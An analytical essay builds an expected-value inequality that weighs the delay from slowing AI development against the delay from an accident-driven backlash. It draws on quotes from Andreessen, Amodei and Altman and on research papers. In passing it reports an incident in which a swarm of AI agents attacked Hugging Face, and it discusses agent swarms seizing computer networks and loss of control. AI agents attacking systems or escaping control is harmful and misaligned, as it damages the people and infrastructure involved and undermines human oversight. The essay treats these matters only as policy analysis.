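# Comparing the delay from cautious AI development with the delay from an accident and its backlash

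## The two delays being compared

The companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) expect large benefits from it, above all in medicine, and slower development would delay those benefits. A bad enough accident could delay them too, if voters, governments or courts responded by restricting the technology. Both delays can be measured in years, so they can be compared to judge whether fast or cautious development would get the benefits to people sooner.

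The investor and Netscape founder Marc Andreessen put the case for speed bluntly in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto." Axios's *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) highlights his remark that medicine is in the stone age compared with what human and machine intelligence could do together. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen* includes his lines on causes of death that AI could fix, among them car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire, and his main claim: "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." He called it a form of murder when people die whom AI would have saved had nobody held it back.

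Apart from the word "murder", the reasoning is simple and, as far as it goes, sound. A disease keeps killing people until somebody finds a cure. If slower AI development delays the cure by a year, the people who die of the disease in that year die because of the delay. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and the best-known advocate of slowing down, accepts this. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

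If an accident led to years of restriction, that would also slow AI down, and Andreessen's premise that "any" deceleration costs lives would apply to it too. His sentence treats caution as the only possible cause of delay. Someone who wants cures early therefore has to ask whether going fast makes such an interruption more likely, and how long it would last. Fortune (2023) asked at the time about the lives that AI might end, which is a fair but separate question about direct harm.

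### Chernobyl and the Hindenburg

Advocates of this reply usually argue by analogy. One example is *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, a Just Security commentary that CNAS, a Washington think tank on security policy, also carried on its site in March 2025. The commentary argues that one large disaster in cybersecurity, critical infrastructure or biotechnology would destroy public trust and lead legislators to pass restrictive rules. AI development would then stall, delaying applications such as drug discovery. The commentary compares this to nuclear power, which lost public support after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986.

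The commentary opposes heavy-handed regulation and does not call for slower development. It recommends light oversight, a central system for reporting AI incidents, and a government with enough technical staff to anticipate problems. So a person can believe that accidents cause delays and still think that slowing down is the wrong way to prevent them.

Michael Wooldridge, a professor at Oxford, gave a similar warning in February 2026, drawing a comparison with the Hindenburg, the German passenger airship that burned in 1937. RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026) connects the warning to his Royal Society lecture and gives two of his examples: a lethal software update for self-driving vehicles and an AI-driven breach of airline systems. He predicts that commercial pressure to release products will cause such a failure, and thinks it could permanently damage public trust. According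 to Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026), he stressed that the talk was not a critique of AI.

These two comparisons describe different outcomes. After Chernobyl, nuclear power slowed but many countries went on using it. The Hindenburg disaster ended passenger airships, yet travellers lost rather little because aeroplanes soon carried them across the Atlantic. People can lose a technology without losing its benefits, so how much harm a halt to AI would do depends partly on whether ordinary medical research would reach the same cures.

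Chernobyl and the Hindenburg make it believable that an accident can stall a technology, but they are poor evidence of how often that happens. Both are famous because the aftermath was so bad, and people looking for an analogy seldom choose accidents after which an industry carried on. Cars, for example, have killed great numbers of people since their early decades, and no country has given them up.

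### The dispute in 2026

When Andreessen wrote, hardly anyone with influence over AI companies was asking them to slow down, and Fortune doubted that anyone was seriously asking for it in science and medicine. Amodei himself thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

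By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And in July a swarm of AI agents (programs that pursue a task on their own over many steps) belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaves no better could take over much of the world's computer network and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly, and thinks even an extra year or two would help a great deal.

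Amodei's best argument, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), is that the odds of disaster depend on how companies train, test and safeguard a model, so time spent on that work can reduce the risk. He considers stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, and proposes a law that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement.

President Donald Trump refused. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, and he called the companies' fears a hoax. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports his view that a smart president is all the protection the country needs. In Ireland, he said some rules would be necessary but accused critics of raising dangers that "won't happen", dpa-AFX reported in *Trump Says AI Going To Be More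 Good Than Bad* (2026).

NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'* summarizes the serious argument behind the insults, which is that the government already has strong criminal and regulatory powers over AI companies, and that China would gain most if the United States slowed. At its strongest, the argument is that a country that slows alone gives up its lead and leaves the dangerous work to somebody else. Amodei takes this seriously enough to want coordination between governments. But the same fear is also a reason not to rush, because a slowdown after an accident could let China overtake the United States too, as the Just Security commentary points out.

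Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is harder to classify. In October 2026 he told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, which sounds like Andreessen's view. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Says AI's Benefits Are Worth 'Bad Things Happening'* (2026) notes that he had also agreed with Amodei's call to slow the most advanced models. He tolerates some harm because he expects people to do far more good than bad with the technology, and because he thinks a world with no hacks and no scams would have to leave AI in the hands of a single guardian. Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026) also quotes him as saying that bad things will happen while "society figures out the resilience". At least in these remarks, Altman weighs harm against benefit without considering the chance that one of the bad things delays the benefits.

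Senator Bernie Sanders holds the opposite position. He wants an immediate halt to advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. Common Dreams' *'Global Financial Crisis?* quotes his answer to Altman, a list of harms that runs from tens of millions of lost jobs to mass extinction. The list is a good debating reply, but no single calculation can cover everything on it, because the world could recover from a financial crisis but not from extinction.

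### The terms

The *caution delay* is how much later the benefits arrive because development is slowed, assuming no accident happens. This assumption avoids counting an accident in both delays. The caution delay is measured by when people receive the benefits, so taking an extra year to train a model may delay a new drug by a year, or by much less if something else would have held up the drug during that year anyway.

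A *serious accident* is harm that people attribute to an AI system and that is large enough to provoke demands for restriction, but from which society recovers. The definition uses attribution because people react to what they blame, whether or not engineers later agree with them. A chatbot giving one user a wrong date is far too minor to count. The Hugging Face attack is a borderline case. It did little damage, but the head of a rival company asked the whole industry to slow down partly because of it.

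The definition also has an upper limit. Here, a *catastrophe* ends the benefits for good, as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI would. Altman has long made a similar distinction. In an interview excerpted in the LessWrong post *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he separated "accidental misuse", which he could picture clearly, from a worst case he called "lights out for all of us". He maintained this distinction in October 2026, when he said that the bad things he would accept do not include a serious loss of control.

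Catastrophes need separate treatment because a serious accident delays AI's benefits by an amount an analyst can estimate, while a catastrophe means they never come. Even a tiny chance of catastrophe would outweigh every other term in a comparison of delays. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, sees a strong chance that everyone could die in the immediate future unless AI development slows. If he is right, the length of a regulatory freeze hardly matters. The comparison is useful to people who doubt him, or who want to know whether caution would prevent at least as much delay as it causes, even with catastrophe left out.

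The permanent loss of trust that Wooldridge describes falls between the two, because society recovers but AI does not, or not for a very long time. It belongs with the serious accidents, as an extreme case, if the benefits can still arrive eventually by some route.

*Backlash* is the reaction of the public, governments, courts, investors and customers against a technology after an accident. Journalists use the word more loosely. The Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has 'not done a very good job'* (2026) describes a rising backlash against AI companies and the construction of data centres. That hostility arose without an accident. It may well strengthen the reaction to a future accident, but it would slow AI with or without one, so it would be a mistake to count it as part of the delay an accident causes.

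A backlash can also come from courts, investors or customers. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, dismissed Amodei's appeal as an attempt to get rules that would hold back newer rivals. To question the companies' motives, he also told them that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a seriously damaging cyberattack. Lawsuits on that scale could slow a company down without any new law, and so could a frightened investor or a hospital that cancels a contract.

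Recovery time and setback length are easy to confuse. *Recovery time* is the time from an accident until the technology regains a stated mark, such as return to service or its earlier growth path. *Setback length* is how many years later the benefits arrive because of the backlash, after counting partial progress and catch-up, the faster progress that can follow a pause. Suppose a government bans an AI system for designing drugs and lifts the ban four years later. The recovery time, measured to return to service, is four years. But chemists kept working with older tools during the ban, and the company moved quickly with better computers afterwards, so the first drug reached patients only two years later than it would have without the ban. The setback length is two years. Histories of accidents mostly record recovery times, but the comparison with caution needs setback lengths. Using recovery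 times instead will usually overstate the delay that accidents caused.

### Expected value

A caution delay happens in any case, while a setback happens only if things go wrong. Comparing them requires *expected value*, the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

Consider a commuter with two roads to work. The motorway takes 40 minutes, but one morning in ten a crash blocks it and adds an hour. The back road takes 50 minutes every day. Her expected time on the motorway is 40 minutes plus a tenth of 60, or 46 minutes, so the motorway is faster on average.

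She will never have a 46-minute drive, because she is early most days and very late now and then. If crashes became common enough, or took long enough to clear, the back road would be the better choice, even though it could still be slower on most mornings. Slowing AI down is awkward to defend for the same reason. The policy could be right on average and still look like a waste of time in the most likely outcome, because nobody sees the accident that did not happen.

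Cautious AI development would still carry some risk of a serious accident, just as the back road still has crashes, so what matters is how much caution lowers that risk. Measured in years, caution is worthwhile when it adds less delay than it is expected to prevent. The commuter can learn the odds of a crash by driving to work every day, but the world will develop this technology only once. The odds of an AI accident have to be estimated from other technologies, smaller incidents and judgement, and those estimates will be much rougher than hers.

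## Writing the comparison as a formula

The comparison for AI needs one number that the commuter's did not, because a serious accident need not lead to any restriction at all.

### Deriving the inequality

The *accident probability* (a) is the chance of at least one serious accident before the benefits arrive, written a_f on the fast path and a_c on the cautious one. The *trigger chance* (q) is the chance that a serious accident leads to a backlash that slows the technology. The setback length (L) and the caution delay (d) are in years. The values below are illustrative.

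Take 100 imaginary worlds that develop AI fast, with a_f = 0.50, q = 0.6 and L = 8 years. Fifty of them have a serious accident. In 30 of those 50 a backlash follows, and each of the 30 gets the benefits eight years late. That makes 240 lost years, or an average of 2.4 years per world:

a_f · q · L = 0.50 × 0.6 × 8 = 2.4 years

Now let the same 100 worlds slow down by a year, and suppose that this halves the accident probability, so that a_c = 0.25. All 100 worlds lose the year they gave up on purpose. Twenty-five have an accident anyway, and 15 of those go on to lose another eight years. The total is 100 + 120 = 220 lost years, or 2.2 per world:

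d + a_c · q · L = 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 × 8 = 2.2 years

Caution gives the shorter expected delay when d + a_c·q·L is smaller than a_f·q·L. Subtracting a_c·q·L from both sides leaves

d < (a_f − a_c) · q · L

The left side of the formula is the delay that caution causes, and the right side is the delay it is expected to prevent. In the example, a year of caution prevents an expected 1.2 years of setback, for a net gain of 0.2 years, or about ten weeks.

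A small change in any of the terms would eliminate the ten-week margin. A term's *break-even value* is the value at which both paths have the same expected delay, with the other terms held fixed.

| Term | Value in the example | Caution has the shorter expected delay if the term is |
|---|---|---|
| Caution delay (d) | 1 year | below 1.2 years |
| Accident probability, fast path (a_f) | 0.50 | above 0.46 |
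| Accident probability, cautious path (a_c) | 0.25 | below 0.29 |
| Trigger chance (q) | 0.6 | above 0.5 |
| Setback length (L) | 8 years | above 6.7 years |

An error of about four percentage points in either accident probability would reverse the answer, and nobody can estimate the chance of an AI accident that precisely, so the result with these inputs should be treated as a tie. The inequality is more useful when its two sides are far apart, or when an analyst has some confidence that a term is well above or below its break-even value.

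The inequality also compares only two given paths, one fast and one cautious. To choose how much caution to take, an analyst has to assess each additional month separately. With q = 0.6 and L = 8, lowering the accident probability by one percentage point prevents 0.048 years of expected delay, so an extra month of caution reduces total expected delay only if it lowers that probability by more than about 1.7 percentage points. The first months of safety work probably achieve more than the later ones, so a two-year slowdown could be better than none but worse than a one-year slowdown.

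Using the same q and L for both paths keeps the algebra simple, but the true values may differ. Legislators might forgive a company that had visibly taken care, or they might conclude that no company can be trusted if even a careful one failed. An analyst who has reason to expect either reaction can give each path its own values and compare a_f·q_f·L_f with d + a_c·q_c·L_c.

### Earlier versions of the argument

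The inequality reconstructs an argument that people have mostly made in words. No earlier work appears to contain it in this form, though several come close.

Nidhi Kalra, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, described both sides of the comparison for driverless cars in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). Waiting for perfect cars leaves error-prone people at the wheel, and about 30,000 people a year were dying on American roads. Releasing cars that are not yet as safe as human drivers might save lives overall if their makers used the early years to improve them quickly. But she warned that the public backlash after an inevitable crash could stop the whole industry. She did not estimate how likely the backlash was or how long the industry would be stopped.

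The argument also appeared as an April Fools' joke in *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides*, a post addressed to the campaign group PauseAI and its opponents, the "effective accelerationists" who want AI developed as fast as possible. The post advises accelerationists to accept measured caution now, because a disaster could frighten the public into a slowdown lasting decades. The author disowned the strategy at the end, saying that AI safety is not a game. One commenter took the argument seriously, agreeing that accelerationists would do better to accept a slowdown now in exchange for more powerful AI later.

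*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), a game-theory paper on technology races, is the nearest precedent among formal models. It concludes that fast and unsafe development is better for the whole population when the risk of setbacks or disaster is low compared with the speed gained. This condition is close to the inequality, but "setbacks or disaster" combines a recoverable delay with a permanent loss.

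Other models of timing include a downside to waiting, but they weigh it against something worse than a backlash. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Waiting gives the surgeons time to improve, but the patient may die first. In his model a failed launch kills everyone. The model therefore leaves out the case that matters here, in which the operation goes wrong, the patient survives, and the hospital stops operating for eight years.

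Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) also weighs the background dangers of waiting against the one-off danger of launching. In Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has slowed to the rate at which background danger accumulates. The month-by-month test above follows the same logic but counts lost years instead of lost lives. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo study a regulator who can learn about a technology either by letting it grow, which risks irreversible harm, or by waiting, which delays the gains. They find that a cap on how fast the technology grows, revised as evidence comes in, gives the best guarantee against the worst case.

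### The accidents that caution does not prevent

People who make the argument informally tend to compare the caution delay with the whole accident term, as a choice between giving up one year and risking the loss of 2.4. The condition for caution then becomes d < a_f·q·L. Omitting a_c amounts to assuming that no serious accident can happen once developers are careful.

In the example, this common version gives an expected delay of 2.4 years for speed and 1 year for caution, so caution seems to save 1.4 years when it really saves 0.2. It also lowers the break-even setback length from 6.7 years to 3.3. If the true setback were five years, someone using the common version would choose caution even though speed had the shorter expected delay.

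The April Fools' post, for instance, says that rushing ahead "virtually guarantees" a disaster that turns the public against AI, and that caution could prevent the resulting slowdown. Even if both statements are true, they don't establish how likely the disaster would still be if everyone were careful, and the comparison depends on how much caution lowers the probability of an accident. With the example's other values, caution has to remove at least 42% of that probability to offset a year's delay.

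There are good reasons to expect a_c to stay well above zero. A slowdown applies mostly to new models, while existing ones stay in use and can still cause harm or help people cause it. Bostrom includes this among the ways a pause could backfire, because a longer pause means longer exposure to existing AI without the better AI that might have helped contain it. In a related field, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, criticize economic models in which stagnation is perfectly safe. They point out that if a risky technology already exists, further progress may lower the danger.

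Caution can also slow down the learning that makes a technology safer. Kalra calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. This would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night, more than 12 years, and a fleet of 10,000 six weeks. The comparison with AI is imperfect because developers can learn a good deal from tests before release, but some failures appear only when many people use a system. A slowdown that prevents this learning might hardly reduce a_c.

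### More time for accidents

A slower path also leaves more time in which an accident can happen. By definition, a_c covers the whole period until the benefits arrive, so a careful estimate already includes this added risk. But people who say that caution would halve the risk often mean the yearly risk, and halving that does not halve the total risk if there are more years.

The chance of an accident per unit of time, given that none has happened yet, is called the *hazard*. Suppose that the fast path takes five years, with a 6% yearly hazard of an accident that triggers a setback. (The trigger chance is already in that figure, so it must not be multiplied in again.) The cautious path takes six years at 3% a year. With L = 8, the expected delays are

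fast path: 0.06 × 5 × 8 = 2.4 years

cautious path: 1 + 0.03 × 6 × 8 = 2.44 years

The fast path is now slightly better. Its total is still 2.4 years, because five years at 6% come to 0.30, the same as 0.50 × 0.6 before. The cautious path would also have stayed at 2.2 years if it had lasted only five years. Its sixth year adds 0.03 × 8 = 0.24 years of expected setback, slightly more than the 0.2 years by which it was ahead.

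If h_f and h_c are the two yearly hazards of a setback-triggering accident and T is the length of the fast path in years, caution gives the shorter expected delay when

d + h_c · (T + d) · L < h_f · T · L

The caution delay appears twice on the left side, once as time lost and once as extra exposure. With the same hazards, caution now breaks even at a delay of 0.97 years instead of 1.2, and at a setback length of 8.3 years instead of 6.7. If developers slowed down but the hazard stayed at 6% for six years, the expected delay would rise to 3.88 years. In this calculation, delay helps only if somebody uses the time to lower the hazard.

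Multiplying a yearly hazard by a number of years gives the expected number of accidents, which is slightly different from the chance of at least one. In an example from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, but the probability that the event happens is about 11%, because the 0.12 also counts repeat events. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) also uses the general formula for this probability, 1 − e^(−H), where H is the hazard added up over time. H is 0.30 for the fast path and 0.18 for the cautious path, so the probabilities of at least one accident are 26% and 16%.

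If a second accident would add another eight years of delay, the formula should use the expected number of accidents. If only the first backlash causes delay, it should use the probability of at least one accident, and the expected delays become 2.1 years for speed and 2.3 for caution. This change reduces the expected delay more on the fast path, where repeated accidents are more likely, so in this example it favours speed.

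The extra exposure matters only for danger that builds up with time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) follows Bostrom in calling this state risk, and separates it from step risk, which comes from making an advance and does not grow while developers wait. An extra year between releases would add little danger if most accidents happened when companies released a new and poorly understood model, but a full year's worth if most came from everyday use of models already on the market. Hazard models of AI development include both kinds of risk, and whether a slowdown helps can depend on the balance between them.

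Advocates of speed have a serious argument. In an earlier version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster progress typically lowers the chance that a technology ever destroys civilization, partly because it shortens the time spent at each dangerous level. They are writing about extinction, but the point about time also applies to recoverable accidents. A defender of caution therefore has to show that caution lowers the hazard enough to make up for the longer exposure.

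### Why a bigger benefit does not favour speed

The inequality does not include how good AI's benefits will be, because the benefits cancel. This may look like an omission, since the promise of enormous benefits is the usual argument for hurrying.

If AI would be worth the same amount B in every year after it arrives, the expected loss is B × a_f·q·L on the fast path and B × (d + a_c·q·L) on the cautious path. Dividing both by B leaves the original comparison.

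Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, or 62 million a year. If AI would prevent all of these deaths, the expected delay under the first set of example values would lead to 149 million deaths on the fast path and 137 million on the cautious path. If AI would prevent only one death in ten, the figures would be 14.9 million and 13.7 million. The cautious path has fewer expected deaths from delay in both cases, by the same proportion.

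The choice between the two paths matters more when the benefit is bigger. The gap between them is about 12 million lives with the larger benefit and 1.2 million with the smaller one. But the size of the benefit does not show which path is better. Andreessen's hopes for medicine are a reason to avoid both kinds of delay.

The cancellation depends on three conditions, the first being that every year of delay does the same amount of harm. Suppose instead that each year does 10% more harm than the one before, perhaps because populations are ageing and more people need the cures. An eight-year setback then does as much harm as 11.4 first-year delays, and the expected loss becomes 3.4 first-year delays on the fast path and 2.9 on the cautious one. Rising harm favours caution because it makes long setbacks relatively worse.

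Growth in the benefits can also favour speed. Suppose the benefits start small when AI arrives and grow as people learn to use it, and an analyst counts them up to a fixed date, say 2100. A one-year delay removes the last year, when the benefits are largest, and each additional year of delay removes a year with smaller benefits. The one year that caution is certain to lose therefore weighs more than an average year of a long setback. Discounting, which counts later benefits for less, has a similar effect when the benefits are constant.

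The formula also assumes that both delays postpone the same benefits. If a driverless lorry caused the accident and legislators restricted only vehicles, drug discovery would continue, whereas a general slowdown would delay both lorries and drugs. If the backlash delayed only a third of the benefits, caution would cause one year of full delay to prevent the equivalent of 0.4 years, and speed would have a large advantage. It is just as easy to imagine a backlash that postpones more than the slowdown would. A slowdown in training new models leaves hospitals free to use the tools they have, but a hospital frightened by an accident might switch those off as well. A single B cannot describe either case, so the analyst has to weight each delay by the benefits it postpones.

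Finally, the comparison must include only delay. An accident that kills people does harm that does not depend on the size of AI's benefits, and that harm favours caution if caution makes the accident less likely. A bigger benefit then shifts the comparison somewhat towards speed, because the direct harm becomes relatively small. Once the direct harm is negligible, only the original inequality remains, and increasing the benefit further does not change the result.

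Bostrom found a similar limit in his model. Assuming a better life after superintelligence moves the best launch date earlier at first, but a life 1,000 or 10,000 times better than today's gives much the same date as a more modest improvement, because the best date then depends almost entirely on whether people live to see the benefits.

### One developer or the whole field

The formula can apply to a single company or to all AI developers, but every term must refer to the same level. The levels are easy to mix up because people often discuss development speed company by company and public backlash as something that affects the whole industry.

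If one company pauses for a year, its own products arrive about a year late, but the world's delay can be far shorter if rivals supply the same benefits. Bostrom expects a pause by the leading developer to end once a competitor catches up, and he puts the current lead at a few months.

The protection shrinks too, because rivals carry on and any of them can have the accident that turns the public against AI. Suppose ten equal developers each account for a tenth of the field's progress and a tenth of its accident probability. If one of them slows down for a year and halves its own share of the risk, the field's accident probability falls from 0.50 to 0.475. With q = 0.6 and L = 8, that prevents 0.12 years of expected setback for the world and delays the world by at most about 0.1 years. Caution still wins narrowly for the field as a whole, but both figures are a tenth of those in the earlier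 comparison of 1.2 against 1.

Mixing the levels makes the comparison meaningless, and the error can favor either side. An opponent of the slowdown could compare the year the company itself loses with the 0.12 years of setback the slowdown prevents, and conclude that caution causes far more delay than it avoids. If a supporter instead compared the world's delay of a tenth of a year with the 1.2 years the whole field would save by slowing down together, the delay from caution would seem negligible.

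The 0.12 years matter even to a company that cares only about its own products, because a backlash against the industry would hurt it whichever company caused the accident. But slowing down alone would delay its products by a full year and save only 0.12 years, so it will not do so, even if all ten companies would gain by slowing down together. This is a reason for the kind of coordinated slowdown Amodei wants, and it applies even if no company is reckless or dishonest.

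In some models, each developer bears only its own risk, which avoids the problem. *To regulate or not* (2019), for example, models an AI race in which safe development is slower and more expensive, and a developer that skips the precautions bears the risk alone. This assumption fits a failed product or a lawsuit against one firm, but it fits a backlash poorly, because laws written after an accident usually apply to careful companies as well.

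Rivals may also respond to a slowdown by narrowing the gap, in which case the field's accident probability might not fall. In Gan's model of two competing countries, two rules lower the leading country's own chance of catastrophe but raise the world's, because they slow the leader late in the process, when the follower can catch up and have highly capable systems of its own. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control, not a recoverable accident, and the numbers come from an illustrative scenario. If accidents behaved the same way, a_c for the whole field would be higher than a_f, and even a very short slowdown by the leader would lengthen the expected delay.

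## Estimating the delay that caution causes

The worked example assumed that caution would delay the benefits of AI by exactly one year. Real proposals rarely include an estimate of the delay. They involve weeks of testing, slower development or a halt with no end date, so an analyst has to work out how much later people would receive the benefits.

### What the proposals would slow

The mildest proposals would have outsiders test a model before its release. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) called for mandatory tests of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other dangers. Amodei took the idea from aviation, where a regulator can ground an unsafe aeroplane. He did not say how long the tests would take. If they took six weeks, each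 model would reach the public six weeks late, but the delays would not add up, because a company could train its next model while examiners tested the last one.

Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports a later proposal by Amodei for an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a newly trained model to help build a more powerful one. If four generations of models each depend on the one before, four such waits would add eight months to a year. The actual delay would probably be shorter, since researchers could keep working with the older model during each wait.

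The best-known pause proposal is the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in March 2023. It asked developers for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Existing products would have stayed on the market, and work on smaller models could have continued.

Amodei's "extra year or two", from September 2026, is already a measure of delay, since it is the additional time before models reach critical levels of capability. He would let companies keep training models but have them spend longer making each one safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels in his plan for cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The ban would delay hardly any of AI's benefits, while the pause could delay nearly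 all of them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that fears human extinction from superintelligence, has proposed the longest halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, potentially for decades. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the number used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. It would also restrict research into better training methods. People could keep using existing AI, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

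Two slowdowns of equal length can delay very different things. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) uses "slowing down AI" to cover a general loss of speed, a halt to one dangerous category of work, and a shift of researchers from riskier projects to safer ones. Such a shift could even bring some benefits forward, if the safer projects include medical tools. Other proposals are too vague for anyone to estimate the delay they would cause. When Anthropic floated a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI, Scientific American found it short on specifics.

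### Converting a slower pace into years

In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, an August 2025 interview, John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, asked Amodei whether the big risk was too little AI, because bad regulation might greatly reduce people's welfare. Amodei replied that the real trade-off might be accepting 9% economic growth instead of 10% to "buy insurance against all of these risks".

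One percentage point sounds like very little, and it is easy to convert into years. At 10% a year, an economy grows to 2.59 times its original size in ten years. To find how long the same growth takes at 9%, divide the logarithms of the two yearly growth factors:

10 × ln(1.10) / ln(1.09) = 11.06 years

The delay is therefore about one year per decade. A level of wealth that was five years off arrives about six months late, and one that was 20 years off arrives more than two years late. If growth fell to 9% for only two years and then returned to 10%, the delay would grow to about ten weeks and then stop growing.

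For a temporary slowdown, a rough rule is

delay = length of the slowdown × (1 − slowed speed ÷ normal speed)

Two years at half speed delay progress by one year, and so does a one-year pause, where the speed is zero. The same rule gives the speed needed for a chosen delay. Suppose that dangerous capabilities are two years away at full speed. Gaining Amodei's extra year would mean taking three years instead, at two thirds of full speed, and gaining two years would mean going at half speed. Either slowdown is much sharper than the one he described to Collison, which would keep about nine tenths of the speed.

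Amodei offered the 9% figure as an illustration and gave no evidence that good precautions would reduce growth by one percentage point. In the same answer, he hoped for some precautions that would not slow the technology at all. Growth is also a poor measure of progress toward a particular benefit, since an economy can grow by 9% or 10% without anyone curing a given disease.

### Catch-up after a pause

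The final delay can be shorter than the pause because developers can catch up afterward. During the pause, they keep gathering what their next model needs, mainly chips and better training methods.

Computing capacity and the efficiency of AI development have both been growing quickly. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the industry's computing capacity roughly triples each year. He also said that a data centre takes a year or two to build. Many data centres ordered before a short pause would therefore probably open during it or soon afterwards.

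Suppose that chips and methods each account for half of a developer's progress, and that a 12-month pause stops only the large training runs. New chips still arrive on schedule and add six months' worth of progress. Researchers can test new methods only on small models, so methods advance at half their usual speed and add three months' worth. When the pause ends, the developer can start training a model with nine months of progress behind it, which puts it three months behind schedule instead of twelve.

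Some people still lose more than three months. A model that would have gone into training one month into the twelve-month pause is delayed by eleven months, and anyone who needed that particular model waits just as long. The three-month figure applies to benefits that depend on later models. An analyst who thinks most of AI's value lies many years ahead can use three months, while one who expects the next model to transform medicine should use close to the full length of the pause.

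How much developers can catch up after a pause depends on what work it allows. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research largely because better methods would otherwise undo their limit on computation. If methods kept improving threefold a year, developers could train a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 within the limit after about 15 months. If a pause also stops research, developers will have far fewer new methods to help them catch up afterwards.

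A long pause can also destroy some of what developers would need afterwards. Investors might leave, and chip makers might cancel new factories. Amodei told Patel that a company that buys computing power assuming very fast growth can go bankrupt if the growth comes a year late. Existing products would still earn money during a pause, so bankruptcy is not inevitable, but developers may not make up the same share of the lost time after a five-year halt as after a six-month one.

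### When a late model means a late benefit

A three-month delay in models need not delay the benefits by three months. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, separates the invention of AI methods from the building of applications and from their adoption, and argues that the three happen on different timescales. But even in a process that takes decades, a year's delay in models delays the benefits by a full year unless some later step would have had to wait for something else anyway.

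Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory pipeline. Suppose that AI would find a drug in 2030 and patients would receive it in 2038. If each step has to wait for the one before, finding the drug in 2031 instead would delay treatment by a year, to 2039. The delay would still be one year if approval took 30 years.

The loss is smaller if drugs are already waiting for approval. Amodei expects that without reform AI will "jam or overload" the pipeline with new drugs, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), an article about Anthropic's research institute, quotes a similar complaint about the "very, very narrow pipes" for drug candidates. If a regulator can handle 50 candidates a year and has 25 waiting when a slowdown cuts off new ones for a year, it works through the 25 in six months and has nothing to do for the other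 six, so the queue absorbs half of the lost year. A queue of 50 would absorb the whole year, although patients might receive weaker drugs than the ones AI would have found in the meantime.

Discoveries can also sit unused when there is no queue. Grace points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to develop a drug from the mould until 1939. If Fleming had noticed the effect a year later, patients might have lost nothing.

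The queue for AI-designed drugs is still a forecast. Amodei also expects AI to find drugs with larger effects, which need smaller trials, and he wants regulators to accept computer simulations in place of some slow experiments. Both changes would shorten the queue, so a delay in AI would delay treatment for patients by more. But a slowdown would also give regulators time to start accepting simulations before the new drugs arrived.

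Other benefits have no approval pipeline. Delaying a coding model affects programmers almost immediately, but a slowdown that exempts specialised medical software might not delay that software at all. The value of d therefore depends on which benefits the analyst cares about most.

The delay from a backlash needs the same conversion, from recovery time to setback length. Suppose the one year and eight years in the worked example were the lengths of the slowdown and of a ban after an accident, and each lost year delayed the public's benefits by only half a year. Then d is 0.5 years instead of 1, and L is 4 years instead of 8. The expected setback that caution prevents falls from 1.2 years to 0.6, so caution still prevents 1.2 times as much delay as it causes. An analyst who converted only d would compare 0.5 years with 1.2 and make caution look far better than it is.

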